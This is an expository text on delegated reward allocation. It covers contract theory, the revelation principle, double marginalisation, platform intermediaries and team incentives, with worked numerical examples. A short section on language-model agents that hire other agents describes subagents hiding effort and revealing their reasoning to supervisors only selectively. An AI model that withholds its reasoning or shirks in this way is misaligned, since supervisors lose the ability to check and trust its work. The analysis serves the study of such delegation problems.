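# Delegating reward allocation to the agents being rewarded

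## What it means to let a paid agent pay others

In delegated reward allocation, one party gives another a reward, and the recipient decides how much to pass on to those whose work it used. This is common outside computing. For instance, a government department pays a prime contractor, which then pays its subcontractors. Economists study such chains in contract theory, the study of how to design pay so that a self-interested party does what the payer wants, and in mechanism design, the wider theory of how rules turn people's reports and actions into outcomes.

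The principal is the party that wants the result and puts up the reward. An agent is a person, firm or program that acts for pay, and a subagent is an agent paid by another agent rather than by the principal. The intermediary is the agent that receives the reward and decides what the others get, whether or not it also produces anything.

Suppose a firm offers 100 for a correct answer to a question and nothing for a wrong one. A coordinating program can deliver the answer, but it needs one supplier to provide a dataset and another to check the result. If the firm pays the 100 to the coordinator and leaves it to pay the suppliers, the coordinator is an intermediary and the suppliers are its subagents.

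A firm can delegate a task without delegating decisions about pay. The coordinator might pick the dataset, tell the checker what to look at and assemble the answer while the firm pays everyone from its own tariff. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes several models of this kind. In one, the principal contracts with both producers but lets each make its own production decisions. In another, which goes back to Calvo and Wellisz (1978), supervisors watch the workers and report on them, and the owner sets the wages. Neither model is a case of delegated reward allocation, because no one below the principal or owner decides what anyone else earns.

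### Four ways to arrange the contracts

Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, a survey of the theory, compares four arrangements. Drawn for the firm and its question, they look like this:

- Direct contracting: two lines run down from the firm, one to the dataset supplier and one to the checker. The firm hears from both and pays both, and there is no coordinator.
- Direct contracting with a supervisor: a third line runs from the firm to the coordinator, which stands on the same level as the suppliers. The coordinator reports what it knows about them, and the firm still sets every payment.
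- Delegation to a producing supplier: one line runs from the firm to the dataset supplier, and another runs on from the dataset supplier to the checker. The dataset supplier receives the 100 and pays the checker out of it.
- Delegation to a non-producing manager: one line runs from the firm to the coordinator, which makes nothing itself, and two lines run from the coordinator to the suppliers.

Only the two delegation arrangements count as delegated reward allocation. Under Mookherjee's strict definition of delegation, contracts and messages pass only between neighbouring layers, so the firm cannot ask the checker whether the dataset supplier's account is true.

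### What the payer cannot see

Suppose a careful check costs the checker 6 and leaves the answer correct 90% of the time, while a skim costs nothing and leaves it correct 60% of the time. The payer sees only whether the answer was right, so the checker's effort is hidden. The incentive problem this creates is called moral hazard. As *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) points out, an outcome can make one action more likely than another without proving which one the agent took. With a flat fee, the checker therefore does better by skimming. A bonus *b* for a correct answer makes the careful check worthwhile only if 0.9*b* − 6 is at least 0.6*b*, so *b* must be at least 20. With a bonus of 20, the checker collects 18 on average for work that costs it 6.

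The payer could close that gap if it could fine the checker. Paying 8 for a right answer and charging 12 for a wrong one keeps the difference between success and failure at 20 and lowers the checker's average pay to exactly 6. Limited liability rules this out, because it means an agent's pay can fall to zero but no lower.

The pay needed to keep a manager honest can make a project unprofitable for investors. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives the example of a venture that needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time under a diligent manager, but only a quarter of the time under one who abuses the post for a private benefit of 30. To keep a manager with no assets honest, investors must promise 120 on success, or 60 on average, which exceeds the venture's expected surplus of 20. They can profit only if the manager has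 more than 40 of personal wealth to forfeit.

A payer also lacks the supplier's private information. Suppose the dataset costs its supplier either 20 or 40 to prepare, with equal chances, and only the supplier knows which. A coordinator that offers 20 gets the dataset half the time, and one that offers 40 always gets it. When 100 depends on the answer and 18 goes to the checker, the coordinator keeps 32 on average if it offers 40 and 26 if it offers 20. So it offers 40, and a supplier whose cost is 20 makes a profit of 20.

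That extra is an information rent, which is pay an agent gets because it knows something its payer does not. The checker's surplus of 12 is also an information rent, since only the checker knows how hard it looked. In the general formula Mookherjee gives for private costs, the rent shrinks as the supplier's cost rises and reaches zero for the supplier with the highest cost.

A payment rule is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no participant gains by misreporting costs, quality or identity. Paying a supplier whatever cost it names is not truthful, because a supplier with a cost of 20 will name 40. A fixed payment of 40 is truthful, but it gives that supplier a rent of 20. Rules that look fair can also reward misreporting. In Myerson's trading example, an object is worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 20 or 100 to a buyer, and a mediator sets the price halfway between the values they report.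 If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at 0 makes 30 on average by reporting 0 and 45 by reporting 80.

### Why an ideal central scheme cannot lose

The main theoretical result about all four arrangements is the revelation principle. A central scheme can reach any outcome that self-interested participants would reach in equilibrium under any set of rules, with everyone reporting honestly and following the scheme's recommendations.

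For the proof, suppose that under delegation a supplier with a cost of 20 claims 40, and the coordinator, after haggling, pays 35. The firm could instead run a scheme that takes the supplier's true cost in confidence, works out what the supplier would have claimed and what the coordinator would have paid in response, and pays that amount, 35. The supplier has no reason to lie to this scheme, because if reporting a different cost earned it more, it would also have earned more under delegation by making the claim that goes with that cost. The scheme handles effort the same way, by recommending the effort the checker would have chosen under delegation.

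The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the first version of the revelation principle to Gibbard in 1973 and credits Myerson with the most general one, which covers hidden effort and schemes with several stages. It also notes that the principle guarantees only that the good outcome is one equilibrium of the central scheme. The scheme may have worse equilibria, and the participants could end up in one of those.

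Delegation is one more set of rules, so a firm that contracts directly can copy its results. Delegation can therefore match the best central scheme but never beat it. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found that delegation loses nothing if the principal can monitor contributions well enough and the contracts are made in the right order, and that these conditions are generally necessary. Without them, the chain of contracts suffers double marginalisation, the loss that arises when each level adds its own margin.

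The comparison has to involve the same parties in both arrangements. Suppose the coordinator has learnt what the dataset really costs. As a supervisor on a fixed fee (left out of the sums here), it gains nothing by hiding this, so the firm pays the supplier the true cost, either 20 or 40, and its average outlay, including the checker's 18, is 48. As a manager, the coordinator pays the supplier's true cost and keeps whatever is left. The firm can cut the reward from 100 to about 64, but no lower, because the coordinator would then lose money whenever the dataset costs 40. At 64 the average outlay is 58, the same as if the firm had contracted directly with no coordinator, but the rent now goes to the coordinator instead of the supplier.

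Mookherjee's general conclusion is that, as long as the revelation principle holds, nothing explains why anyone would hand control to a manager who produces nothing. Using a well-informed manager can work better than contracting directly without one, at least when the two inputs complement each other and costs follow a rather special distribution. But the gain comes from the manager's information, which the firm could have had while keeping control of pay.

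### What every case for delegation gives up

The principle assumes that communicating, processing information and writing complicated contracts cost nothing, that the agents do not collude, and that the principal can commit to a scheme and not reopen it later. Delegation can be strictly better only if at least one of these assumptions fails, and Mookherjee sorts the literature by which assumption is dropped.

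Theorists have had most success dropping the assumption that communication is free. Suppose a dataset can cost anything between 20 and 40, but the firm's contract has room for only two entries, "cheap" and "dear". A firm that contracts directly learns only which entry applies, while a dataset supplier that does its own hiring can act on the exact cost. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* (1997), limit the number of contingencies in a contract in this way and find conditions under which the flexibility of delegation is worth more than the lost control. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, report a stronger result from Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2014), that centralised decision-making is strictly worse than some decentralised arrangement once communication is costly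 or limited.

The most obvious reason to delegate is that nobody at the top can work through everything, but the theory behind this reason is the least developed. Models of costly information processing mostly leave out incentives, and in 2009 Mookherjee still described them as being in relative infancy.

The coordinator on a fixed fee told the firm the dataset's true cost because nobody had offered it anything to keep quiet. But a supplier with a cost of 20 receives 20 less when the coordinator reports that cost than when it reports 40, and would gladly share part of the difference in return for the higher report. This kickback is a side payment, a transfer that the principal did not arrange and usually cannot see. Under such collusion, the firm loses the advantage of having the coordinator, and its outlay climbs back towards 58.

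Even so, delegation does not outperform direct contracting. Mookherjee shows that a version of the revelation principle holds again, provided the same agent designs the side deal in both arrangements. A principal who contracts directly can then reproduce delegation exactly by offering everyone but the coordinator an empty contract. Collusion alone tends to reduce what the principal loses by delegating, without making delegation better than direct contracting. In Laffont and Martimort's 1998 model, as Bouvard and colleagues describe it, delegation does better only when limits on communication also force the principal to treat the agents identically.

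Commitment is the remaining assumption. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, studied income tax audits and found that a government that cannot bind itself to a full audit policy does worse than one that can. It can make up the whole difference by delegating audit authority to a manager on a simple incentive scheme, but not by keeping the authority and committing to the same publicly observable figures itself.

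### Three ways an intermediary can pay

The theory mostly asks who holds the contracts. It also matters a good deal how the intermediary pays, and there are roughly three possibilities.

With free division of a budget, the coordinator receives the 100 once the answer proves right, then decides what each supplier deserves. It can reward things that no contract could have described, such as an unusually thoughtful check, but it can also keep all the money. A checker who expects that will check carelessly, so free division depends on reputation or the promise of future work. It also depends on the coordinator's judgement, which may come to favour the suppliers or the coordinator itself.

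With a posted price or a bid, the coordinator fixes the amount before the work starts. It offers 40 for the dataset, or takes the lowest bid, and bears the risk of a wrong answer. This works well for a dataset that the buyer can inspect on delivery, but badly for the check, because a checker paid a flat price has little reason to do more than skim.

The coordinator can also promise a pass-through share in advance, which is the fraction of a payment that an intermediary hands on to its suppliers. A 20% share of the 100 is exactly the bonus that makes the checker careful. The dataset supplier needs a little over 44%, since one answer in ten fails and pays nothing, and the coordinator keeps about 36 from each success. A binding share leaves nothing to argue over when the payment arrives, but it cannot adjust to a supplier's costs, so a supplier whose cost is 20 gets the same 44%. If the firm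 dictates the share, the coordinator allocates rewards only by choosing who receives them.

### Programs that hire programs

These questions now arise for software because language-model agents split tasks and pass the pieces to other agents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the economic theory applies directly to such systems. A subagent has read things that its supervisor has not. Its policy is hard to work out from its weights, and it may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all. A supervising model could in principle read everything, but its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is finite, and reading everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. The revelation principle's assumptions of free communication and free processing therefore fail.

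The worked example from Rauba and colleagues understates how much an employer can have to pay to secure hidden effort. The employer earns 2,000 from a gold find and 500 otherwise. Effort raises the chance of a find from one third to two thirds but lowers the worker's utility by 10, while a wage raises that utility by its square root. Rauba and colleagues conclude that a bonus of 100 secures the effort and lifts expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433. But effort adds only one third to the chance of earning the bonus, so the square root of the bonus must be at least 30, and the bonus at least 900. Expected profit with effort is then at most 900, less than the 1,000 the employer would make by paying nothing and accepting the shirking.

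One can reasonably question whether programs respond to pay at all. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. As evidence, it cites changes to the thinking and effort settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that made the program spend less on each task. The provider's interest in limiting its computing costs is enough to explain this behaviour, even if the agent has no secret goals.

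*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats the agent's choice of model and its token budget (how much text it generates on the job) as hidden effort. When the agent earns a fixed share of the output's value, it switches from one model to another at a threshold share. The paper predicts that delegation will increasingly run from AI to AI across open markets. In the system Rauba and colleagues describe, a supervisor assigns the subtasks and combines the results, and no subagent pays another. In an open market, though, a hired program could hire others, and the share that reaches the program doing the work would depend on every intermediary above it.

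## Why each level of a chain takes a margin

An intermediary that decides how much to pass on considers only its own profit. When successive firms in a chain do this, the chain earns less than it could, even if nobody lies or shirks. Economists first showed this for chains that sell goods, where the arithmetic is easiest to follow.

### One, two and three firms in a row

Suppose buyers will buy a quantity *q* of a product at a price *p* = 1 − *q*, and that making and selling it costs nothing. A single firm that does both earns *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at a price of 1/2, where the firm sells 1/2 and earns 1/4.

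Suppose the firm is split into a manufacturer, which sets a wholesale price *w*, and a retailer, which pays *w* per unit and sets the final price. The retailer earns (*p* − *w*)(1 − *p*), so it charges (1 + *w*)/2 and orders (1 − *w*)/2. The manufacturer foresees this and maximises *w*(1 − *w*)/2, which again gives a price of 1/2. The final price rises to 3/4 and sales fall to 1/4. The manufacturer earns 1/8 and the retailer 1/16, for a total of 3/16, which is three quarters of the single firm's profit.

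With a distributor in between, the manufacturer still charges 1/2, the distributor charges 3/4 and the retailer 7/8. Sales fall to 1/8, and the three firms earn 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64, or 7/64 together. The general price formula in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) implies that with this demand every further level halves the quantity sold.

The retailer in the two-firm chain could undo some of the damage by cutting its price from 0.75 to 0.70. Sales would rise from 0.25 to 0.30. The retailer's own profit would fall slightly, from 0.0625 to 0.06, while the manufacturer would gain 0.025, ten times what the retailer lost. But the retailer doesn't receive any of that gain, so it keeps its price at 0.75. This problem is called double marginalisation, and it also hurts buyers, who pay the higher price.

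Economists usually credit the idea to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). Linnemer shows that Spengler gave a numerical example but no formal proof, and that Cournot had proved the essential point in 1838. Cournot considered separate owners of copper and zinc, the ingredients of brass, who set their prices at the same time. With the demand used here, each would charge 1/3, for a total of 2/3. Setting prices one after another, as in a supply chain, raises the total to 3/4. Linnemer finds that sequential pricing gives the higher total unless demand is very convex, which roughly means that sales fall steeply at low prices and then slowly at higher ones.

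The same arithmetic applies to a reward passed down a chain. Suppose a principal values a finished job at 1, and the only available worker's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the principal hires directly, it offers 1/2, the worker accepts half the time, and the principal earns 1/4 on average. If it hires through an intermediary, its best promise is still 1/2, but the intermediary offers the worker only 1/4. The worker then accepts a quarter of the time, and on average the principal earns 1/8 and the intermediary 1/16. A second intermediary would reduce the offer to the worker to 1/8. The result is the same whether the intermediary is a firm, a program or a team leader dividing a budget, as long as it keeps what it does not pay out.

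### Sharing the revenue

The manufacturer can undo the loss by changing how the retailer pays. In a revenue-sharing contract, the retailer pays a wholesale price per unit plus a percentage of its revenue. Cachon and Lariviere (2005), in *Supply Chain Coordination with Revenue-Sharing Contracts*, prove that a suitable wholesale price and percentage lead a single retailer to choose the retail price and quantity that are best for the whole chain. These terms make the retailer's profit a fixed fraction of the chain's profit, so the same choices maximise both.

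When there are no costs, the right wholesale price is zero. A retailer that keeps one third of the revenue then earns *p*(1 − *p*)/3, which is highest at 1/2, the price a single firm would charge. The chain earns the full 1/4, of which the retailer gets 1/12 and the manufacturer 1/6. Both earn more than under the plain wholesale price. Any retailer share between a quarter and a half would leave neither worse off, and the share they agree on depends on bargaining.

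If units cost something to make, the manufacturer has to sell them to the retailer below cost. Suppose each unit costs 0.2 and the retailer keeps half the revenue. The retailer then gets only half the benefit of an extra unit, so it orders the right amount only if it also bears half the cost. That requires a wholesale price of 0.1. The retailer charges 0.6 and sells 0.4 units, and each firm makes a profit of 0.08.

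The manufacturer now depends entirely on what the retailer reports. If the retailer hides a fifth of its takings, its real share is 60%, its profit rises to about 0.104 and the manufacturer's falls to about 0.056. The chain's total profit hardly changes, so the cheating mostly moves money from the manufacturer to the retailer. But a manufacturer that expects cheating may prefer to go back to a plain wholesale price. Hart and Tirole (1990) give this as a reason for firms to merge. Independent units can divert money and misstate their profits, and an owner who controls a unit's assets may be able to stop this.

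Video rental is one example of this contract. Blockbuster, then a large American rental chain, used to pay about $65 for a tape that earned about $3 per rental, so a tape needed 22 rentals to pay for itself. According to Cachon and Lariviere, in 1998 the company agreed to give its suppliers a share of its rental income, probably 30% to 45%, and paid about $8 per tape. If Blockbuster kept half the income, a tape would have paid for itself after about six rentals. Its market share rose from 24% in 1997 to 40% in 2002, though other things could have contributed to that. Cachon and Lariviere also cite better evidence of the contract's effect, a 2000 estimate by Mortimer that revenue sharing raised the whole industry's profit by 7%.

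Not every industry has adopted revenue sharing. Cachon and Lariviere suggest that one reason is the expense of checking the retailer's revenue, which requires at least linking the two firms' information systems. Revenue shares promised to publishers raise the same difficulty. Revenue sharing also fails when sales depend on effort that the contract cannot specify. If a promotion costs the retailer 6 and adds 10 to revenue, it is worthwhile for the chain as a whole, but a retailer that keeps half the revenue gets back only 5 and will not run it. Revenue sharing also generally fails when rival retailers compete on both price and stock.

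A two-part tariff removes the need to inspect the retailer's books. The manufacturer supplies the product at cost and charges a fixed fee. The retailer keeps all the profit beyond that fee, so it sets the price that maximizes the two firms' combined profit. In the example without costs, any fee between 1/8 and 3/16 would suit both sides. But the retailer must be able to pay the fee even if sales disappoint.

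In a reward chain, the principal knows the intermediary's revenue because it pays the reward itself, but it cannot see the wage the intermediary pays the worker. For the job worth 1, the principal could promise the intermediary one third of the job's value plus two thirds of the wage. The intermediary would then keep a third of the difference between 1 and the wage, so it would offer the worker 1/2, as the principal would have done. The chain would again earn 1/4. This works only if the principal knows the true wage, since an intermediary could otherwise report a wage of 1/2, pay less and keep the difference.

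### Hiring through a platform

*Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in crowdsourcing, where a client pays a platform, which recruits a worker. The client cannot reach the workers or see how the platform chooses or pays them. It sees only the outcome of the task, so it can only promise the platform a payment that depends on the outcome. The platform then runs whatever auction earns it the most.

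In the example, a completed task succeeds half the time and success is worth 4 to the principal, so a completed task is worth 2 on average. Each of two workers has a private cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A principal who could hire directly would give the task to the worker who reports the lower cost and pay that worker the other's reported cost. Workers have no reason to misreport, because a worker's own report affects only whether it gets the job. The higher of the two costs averages 2/3, so the principal keeps 4/3 on average, or about 1.33.

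Suppose instead that the principal promises the platform half of the reward. The platform then expects to receive 1 for a completed task, and it profits most by paying no worker more than 0.5. A quarter of the time, both workers' costs are higher than that, and the platform leaves the task undone even though the principal would have paid either of them.

When the platform's share of the reward is *α*, the most it will pay a worker is also *α*. At least one worker has a cost below *α* with probability 1 − (1 − *α*)², so the principal earns 2(1 − *α*)(1 − (1 − *α*)²) on average. Raising the platform's share gets more tasks done but leaves the principal less from each. The principal earns the most, about 0.77 on average, when the platform's share is about 0.423.

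| Arrangement | Task goes ahead | Principal | Platform | Workers, after costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | Always | 1.33 | none | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Platform's share 42.3% | 67% of the time | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 1.21 |
| Platform's share 50% | 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1.33 |

Compared with direct hiring, the principal loses about 0.56 at its preferred share, and the workers lose about 0.21. The platform gains 0.31 of that combined loss, and the other 0.46 is the value of tasks that nobody does. An even split would create more total value, but the principal chooses the contract and would be slightly worse off with an even split.

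Bai and colleagues define the price of double marginalisation as the principal's earnings under direct hiring divided by its earnings through the platform. Here it is √3, or about 1.73. How large it can get depends on the distribution of what they call a worker's contribution, the expected reward minus the worker's cost. With no assumption about that distribution, the ratio has no upper limit.

The weaker assumption is regularity. A distribution of contributions is regular if a worker's contribution, minus the information rent the principal would have to leave to workers to obtain it, never falls as the contribution rises. If every contribution is also positive and the largest is at most *κ* times the smallest, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the logarithm of *κ*. The stronger assumption is a monotone hazard rate, which means that as a threshold rises, the fraction of the remaining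 workers excluded by each further small step never falls. This rules out long, heavy tails of exceptionally valuable workers. Uniform and exponential distributions both satisfy this assumption. Under it, the worst-case ratio is between *e* (about 2.72) and 3.033, so the principal always keeps at least about a third of what direct hiring would have brought.

Competition among workers shrinks the loss. With the example's costs and rewards, the ratio is 2 for one worker, about 1.27 for ten and about 1.05 for a hundred. Bai and colleagues prove that for any fixed distribution with a monotone hazard rate, the ratio tends to 1 as the number of workers grows, though their general bound approaches 1 very slowly. The principal needs some idea of how many workers there are, because if the number could be anything from one upwards, no fixed share guarantees the principal any given fraction of the direct-hiring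 figure.

All these bounds assume that workers have the same expected results and the same distribution of costs. The model also leaves out hidden effort, because a worker who accepts the task has a known chance of success. That is a serious omission for work like the careful check in the previous section. The model also has only one platform, with sole access to the workers. Bai and colleagues let the principal write the contract on the grounds that real platforms compete for clients, but that competition might also push the platform's margin below what the model predicts.

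### When the chain loses nothing

A 1995 theorem by Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein showed that double marginalisation is avoidable in principle. Mookherjee gives the theorem's conditions for a principal that leaves subcontracting to one of its suppliers, the prime supplier. The principal must observe either what the subcontracting cost or how much of the work the prime supplier did itself. It must sign with the prime supplier before that supplier talks to the subcontractor. The prime supplier must be risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit, and must have no limited liability to protect it from losses.

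To see what each condition does, suppose a principal needs one batch of labelled data. A prime supplier can produce the batch itself or buy it from a rival. Each supplier's cost is private and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best central scheme gives the job to the cheaper supplier and pays it the other's cost, for an average payment of 2/3.

Suppose the principal instead pays the prime supplier a flat price and lets it choose between producing the data and buying it from the rival. A prime supplier whose own cost is 0.6 should buy whenever the rival's cost is below 0.6. But it makes more on average by offering only 0.3, which the rival accepts in 30% of cases rather than 60%. A prime supplier with a cost of 1 would offer 0.5, be refused half the time and then produce the data itself, spending 0.75 on average. The principal must therefore pay 0.75 to be sure of getting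 its data.

The remedy Melumad and colleagues describe is to tax the work that the prime supplier keeps for itself or, equivalently, to subsidise the work it buys in. The supplier states its cost *c* when it signs, receives a fixed 1/2 + *c* − *c*²/2, and pays back *c* if it produces the batch itself. For the supplier with a cost of 0.6, in-house production now costs 1.2 in all, so its most profitable offer to the rival becomes 0.6. The fixed payments are set so that the supplier does best by stating its true cost. The principal pays 2/3 on average, the same as in the central scheme.

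The first condition matters because the principal cannot tax in-house work unless it knows who did the work. If it sees the payment to the rival instead, it can adjust the subsidy to that payment. Where the two suppliers' inputs are perfect complements, so that every answer needs exactly one dataset and one check, the prime supplier cannot shift work towards itself, and Mookherjee notes that the principal then doesn't need to observe either. A subsidy also gives the prime supplier a reason to agree an inflated invoice with its subcontractor, and the theorem assumes that they do not collude.

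Timing matters because the contract is profitable only on average. The supplier with a cost of 0.6 receives a fixed 0.92. If the rival accepts 0.6, the supplier gains 0.32. If the rival refuses, the supplier pays 0.6 back to the principal, spends another 0.6 on production and loses 0.28. It gains 0.08 on average, so it signs. But if it could ask the rival first, it would sign only if the rival agreed. The principal would then have to pay more or go without its data in the 40% of cases where the rival refuses. Mookherjee notes that principals may find it hard to prevent such early conversations.

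The third condition requires the prime supplier to accept that possible loss of 0.28. A risk-averse firm would want extra pay for taking the risk, and a firm with no reserves could not cover the loss at all. The platform example shows why this condition matters. Suppose the principal promised the platform the whole reward of 4 and charged it 4/3 in advance. The platform would lose the full value of every task it left undone, so it would always hire the cheaper worker. After paying the worker 2/3 on average out of an expected 2, it would just recover its fee. The principal would again have its 1.33, without needing to know what the workers earned. But half the time the task would fail, and the platform would lose both the fee and the worker's pay. Bai and colleagues rule the scheme out by assuming that payments to the platform can never be negative.

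McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, centre their account on limited liability. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, a principal buys from a single producer through a manager who at first knows no more about the producer's cost than the principal does. The manager then learns the cost by dealing with the producer, but the principal does not. The manager earns an information rent on that knowledge, and because it has limited liability, the principal cannot recover the rent by charging a fee in advance. The principal can recover some of the rent by paying the manager less than the full value of what it adds, but this makes the firm produce inefficiently, as McAfee and McMillan (1990) explain in an earlier version under the same title. The loss grows with the distance between the person who has the information and the person who decides. McAfee and McMillan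 conclude that a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry.

However, a long chain does no harm by itself. Mookherjee reports later work with Reichelstein in which a hierarchy of any depth matches the best central scheme, provided that the three conditions hold and the production process divides cleanly into departments and sub-departments. Contracts go down the hierarchy first, then cost reports come up, with each manager adding up the figures from below, and finally production targets go down. Each manager runs a profit centre and is paid in proportion to its profit. So whether a fourth or fifth level costs the principal anything depends on whether the intermediaries can absorb losses and whether the level above can see what they bought. Large contractors with ample funds might meet the conditions. Salaried managers mostly would not, and neither would a small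 program operator that has to pay for its computing before it earns anything.

### Putting suppliers under one manager

A principal with several suppliers can deal with each separately or through one manager who represents them all. If the manager already knows the suppliers' costs, appointing one amounts to merging the suppliers into a single firm. Whether that helps the principal depends on if their products are complements or substitutes.

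Merging tends to help when the products are complements. Cournot's copper and zinc owners, each charging 1/3, sold 1/3 and earned 2/9 between them. A single owner of both metals would charge 1/2 in total, sell 1/2 and earn 1/4. The merged owner earns more and buyers pay less, because an owner of both metals takes into account that raising the price of one reduces sales of the other. A dataset and the check on it are complements in the same way, since a supplier that exaggerates its cost may end the whole project and, with it, the other supplier's profit.

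Merging workers who are substitutes removes the competition between them. If the two workers from the platform example, either of whom could do the task, are put under a manager who knows both their costs, the principal's best offer to the manager is a flat 2/3. The manager accepts whenever the cheaper worker's cost is below 2/3, which happens eight times in nine. The principal's average profit falls from 1.33 to about 1.19. This is still more than the 0.77 it gets through the platform, because a manager who knows the workers' costs pays them no information rents and so turns down fewer tasks.

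Mookherjee's survey finds the same pattern in general models of procurement, but the favorable result for complements is less robust than the result for substitutes. A manager who knows two costs can coordinate its reports of both, which makes it harder to keep honest than two suppliers who know one cost each. Theorists have therefore established the gain only for perfect complements with the special cost distribution mentioned earlier. On this reasoning, a principal has more to fear from a coordinator that controls all the rival sources of one kind of data than from one that brings together a dataset, a checker and a writer.

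### What a labelling contract paid

Workers who label data for AI systems often sit at the bottom of such a chain. The journalist Billy Perrigo described one in *TIME* in January 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had hired the outsourcing company Sama to label violent, hateful and sexually abusive text to train a filter for such material. The contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour. Sama's workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, or 11% to 16% of the contract price. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, or about 12% to 30%.

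Without Sama's accounts, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap between price and wage was margin. The $12.50 was a gross price, while the wages were take-home pay after tax. Sama said that its price also had to cover premises, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. In the simplest reward chain, each intermediary passes on half of what it receives, so a worker at the end of three such steps would get an eighth of the price. Workers here got that share too, but with only one known intermediary.

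Even if the intermediary's margin were known, it would not show that the intermediary caused the low wage. Workers' pay also depends on what other jobs are open to them, and a client hiring directly in Nairobi might have paid much the same. The pass-through share also doesn't measure the harm from double marginalisation, which is the work that never takes place. In the platform example, raising the platform's share from 42% to 50% lowers the fraction of its income that reaches the workers from about 46% to 44%, but more tasks go ahead and the workers earn more in total. Finding the intermediary's effect would require comparing how much clients bought and what workers earned when similar labelling work was bought directly and through a contractor in the same labour market.

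## Giving one team member the budget to divide

The platforms and outsourcing firms in the previous section did none of the paid work themselves. Often, though, the intermediary is also a worker, such as a team leader who divides a bonus pool or a lead bank that splits a loan fee with other banks. Its effort then matters as well as its margin, so the principal has reasons to give it the budget that don't apply to a pure middleman. These reasons start from a problem in teams that have no leader.

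### Why a team that shares everything underworks

Suppose two people make something together. Each chooses an effort *e*, which costs that person *e*²/2, and the product is worth the sum of the two efforts. The surplus is largest when each chooses an effort of 1. The product is then worth 2 and the efforts cost 1 in total, leaving a surplus of 1. If the two split the proceeds equally, each gets only half of what their extra effort adds, so each chooses an effort of 1/2 and the surplus falls to 3/4.

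Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no rule for dividing a team's whole output among its members, equal or not, gives all of them efficient incentives. In the example, a member who cuts effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095, and the product's value falls to 1.9. To deter this, the rule must take at least 0.095 from that member whenever the product is worth 1.9. But the value is the same whichever member slacked, so the rule must take at least 0.095 from the other member too. The two deductions total at least 0.19, but the product's value has fallen by only 0.1, so at least 0.09 would have to leave the team.

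A quicker proof uses calculus. Each member must receive the full value of the last unit produced, but two people cannot both receive all of it. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this a fake proof because it ignores sharing rules with sudden jumps. The argument from the missing 0.1 also covers those rules.

Holmstrom's remedy is to add a principal who takes the money that leaves the team. The principal can pay each member 1 if the product is worth 2, and otherwise pay nothing and keep whatever the team has made. A member who slacks loses 1 to save at most 1/2, so both work. But Eswaran and Kotwal objected in 1984 that the principal now profits from failure, as Buffa, Liu and White recount in *Providing Incentives with Private Contracts* (2022). The principal earns nothing when both members put in 1, but earns 1.9 if one of them stops at 0.9, which is more than enough to bribe that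 member to do so.

Rasmusen (1987) showed that the theorem can also fail when the members are risk-averse. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that an efficient rule that shares out everything generally exists once a team has enough separately measured outputs. If each member makes one kind of effort, a team of two needs three outputs and a team of three needs two. *How to share it out* (2017) gets a similar result for a team with a leader when pay can depend on a ranking of the members' efforts.

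Alchian and Demsetz had proposed a different solution in 1972. One member watches the others and keeps whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, which gives that member, the residual claimant, a reason to watch closely. The proposal works only to the extent that watching reveals effort, which leaves open whether residual claimancy helps when nobody can see how hard anyone works.

In *Hierarchic contracting*, Sanchez and Hortala-Vallve (2005) model risk-averse agents who produce a noisy joint output under contracts that everyone can see. In this model, the principal always earns more by letting one agent, the leader, hire the other than by hiring both directly. At a moderate level of risk, the principal's earnings rise from 0.5 to 0.69. The leader's effort rises from 0.5 to 0.83, supposedly because working harder raises the subordinate's expected pay, which lets the leader offer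 a lower fixed wage.

However, the subordinate agrees to the wage before anyone works. After that, the leader keeps only 0.28 of each extra unit of output, so it would put in an effort of 0.28 rather than 0.83. The gain therefore requires a leader who can commit to an effort in advance. Without that commitment, the leader does best to split the incentive evenly with the subordinate, and the principal earns 0.5, the same as under direct hiring.

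### A leader who can see the other contract

Buffa and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone can see the contracts. In their model, a project yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Two agents choose hidden efforts, each costing half its square, and the chance of success is *e*₁ to the power *α*₁ times *e*₂ to the power *α*₂. The exponents lie between 0 and 1 and measure the agents' skill. The efforts are complements, so each agent's work is worth more the harder the other works. Everyone has limited liability, and the principal pays a total bonus *b* only on success.

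If two agents each have a skill of 1/2, the chance of success is *b*/2 times the square root of the product of their shares. An equal split makes it 0.25*b*.

Suppose one agent, the leader, divides the bonus. A larger share makes the subagent work harder, and for a given effort by the leader, the chance of success is proportional to the cube root of the subagent's share. The leader therefore maximises its own share times the cube root of the subagent's, which means keeping 3/4 of the bonus. The product of the shares falls from 1/4 under an equal split to 3/16, and the chance of success falls by 13%, to about 0.217*b*. In general, the leader keeps half the bonus outright and passes on a fraction of the other half equal to the subagent's skill.

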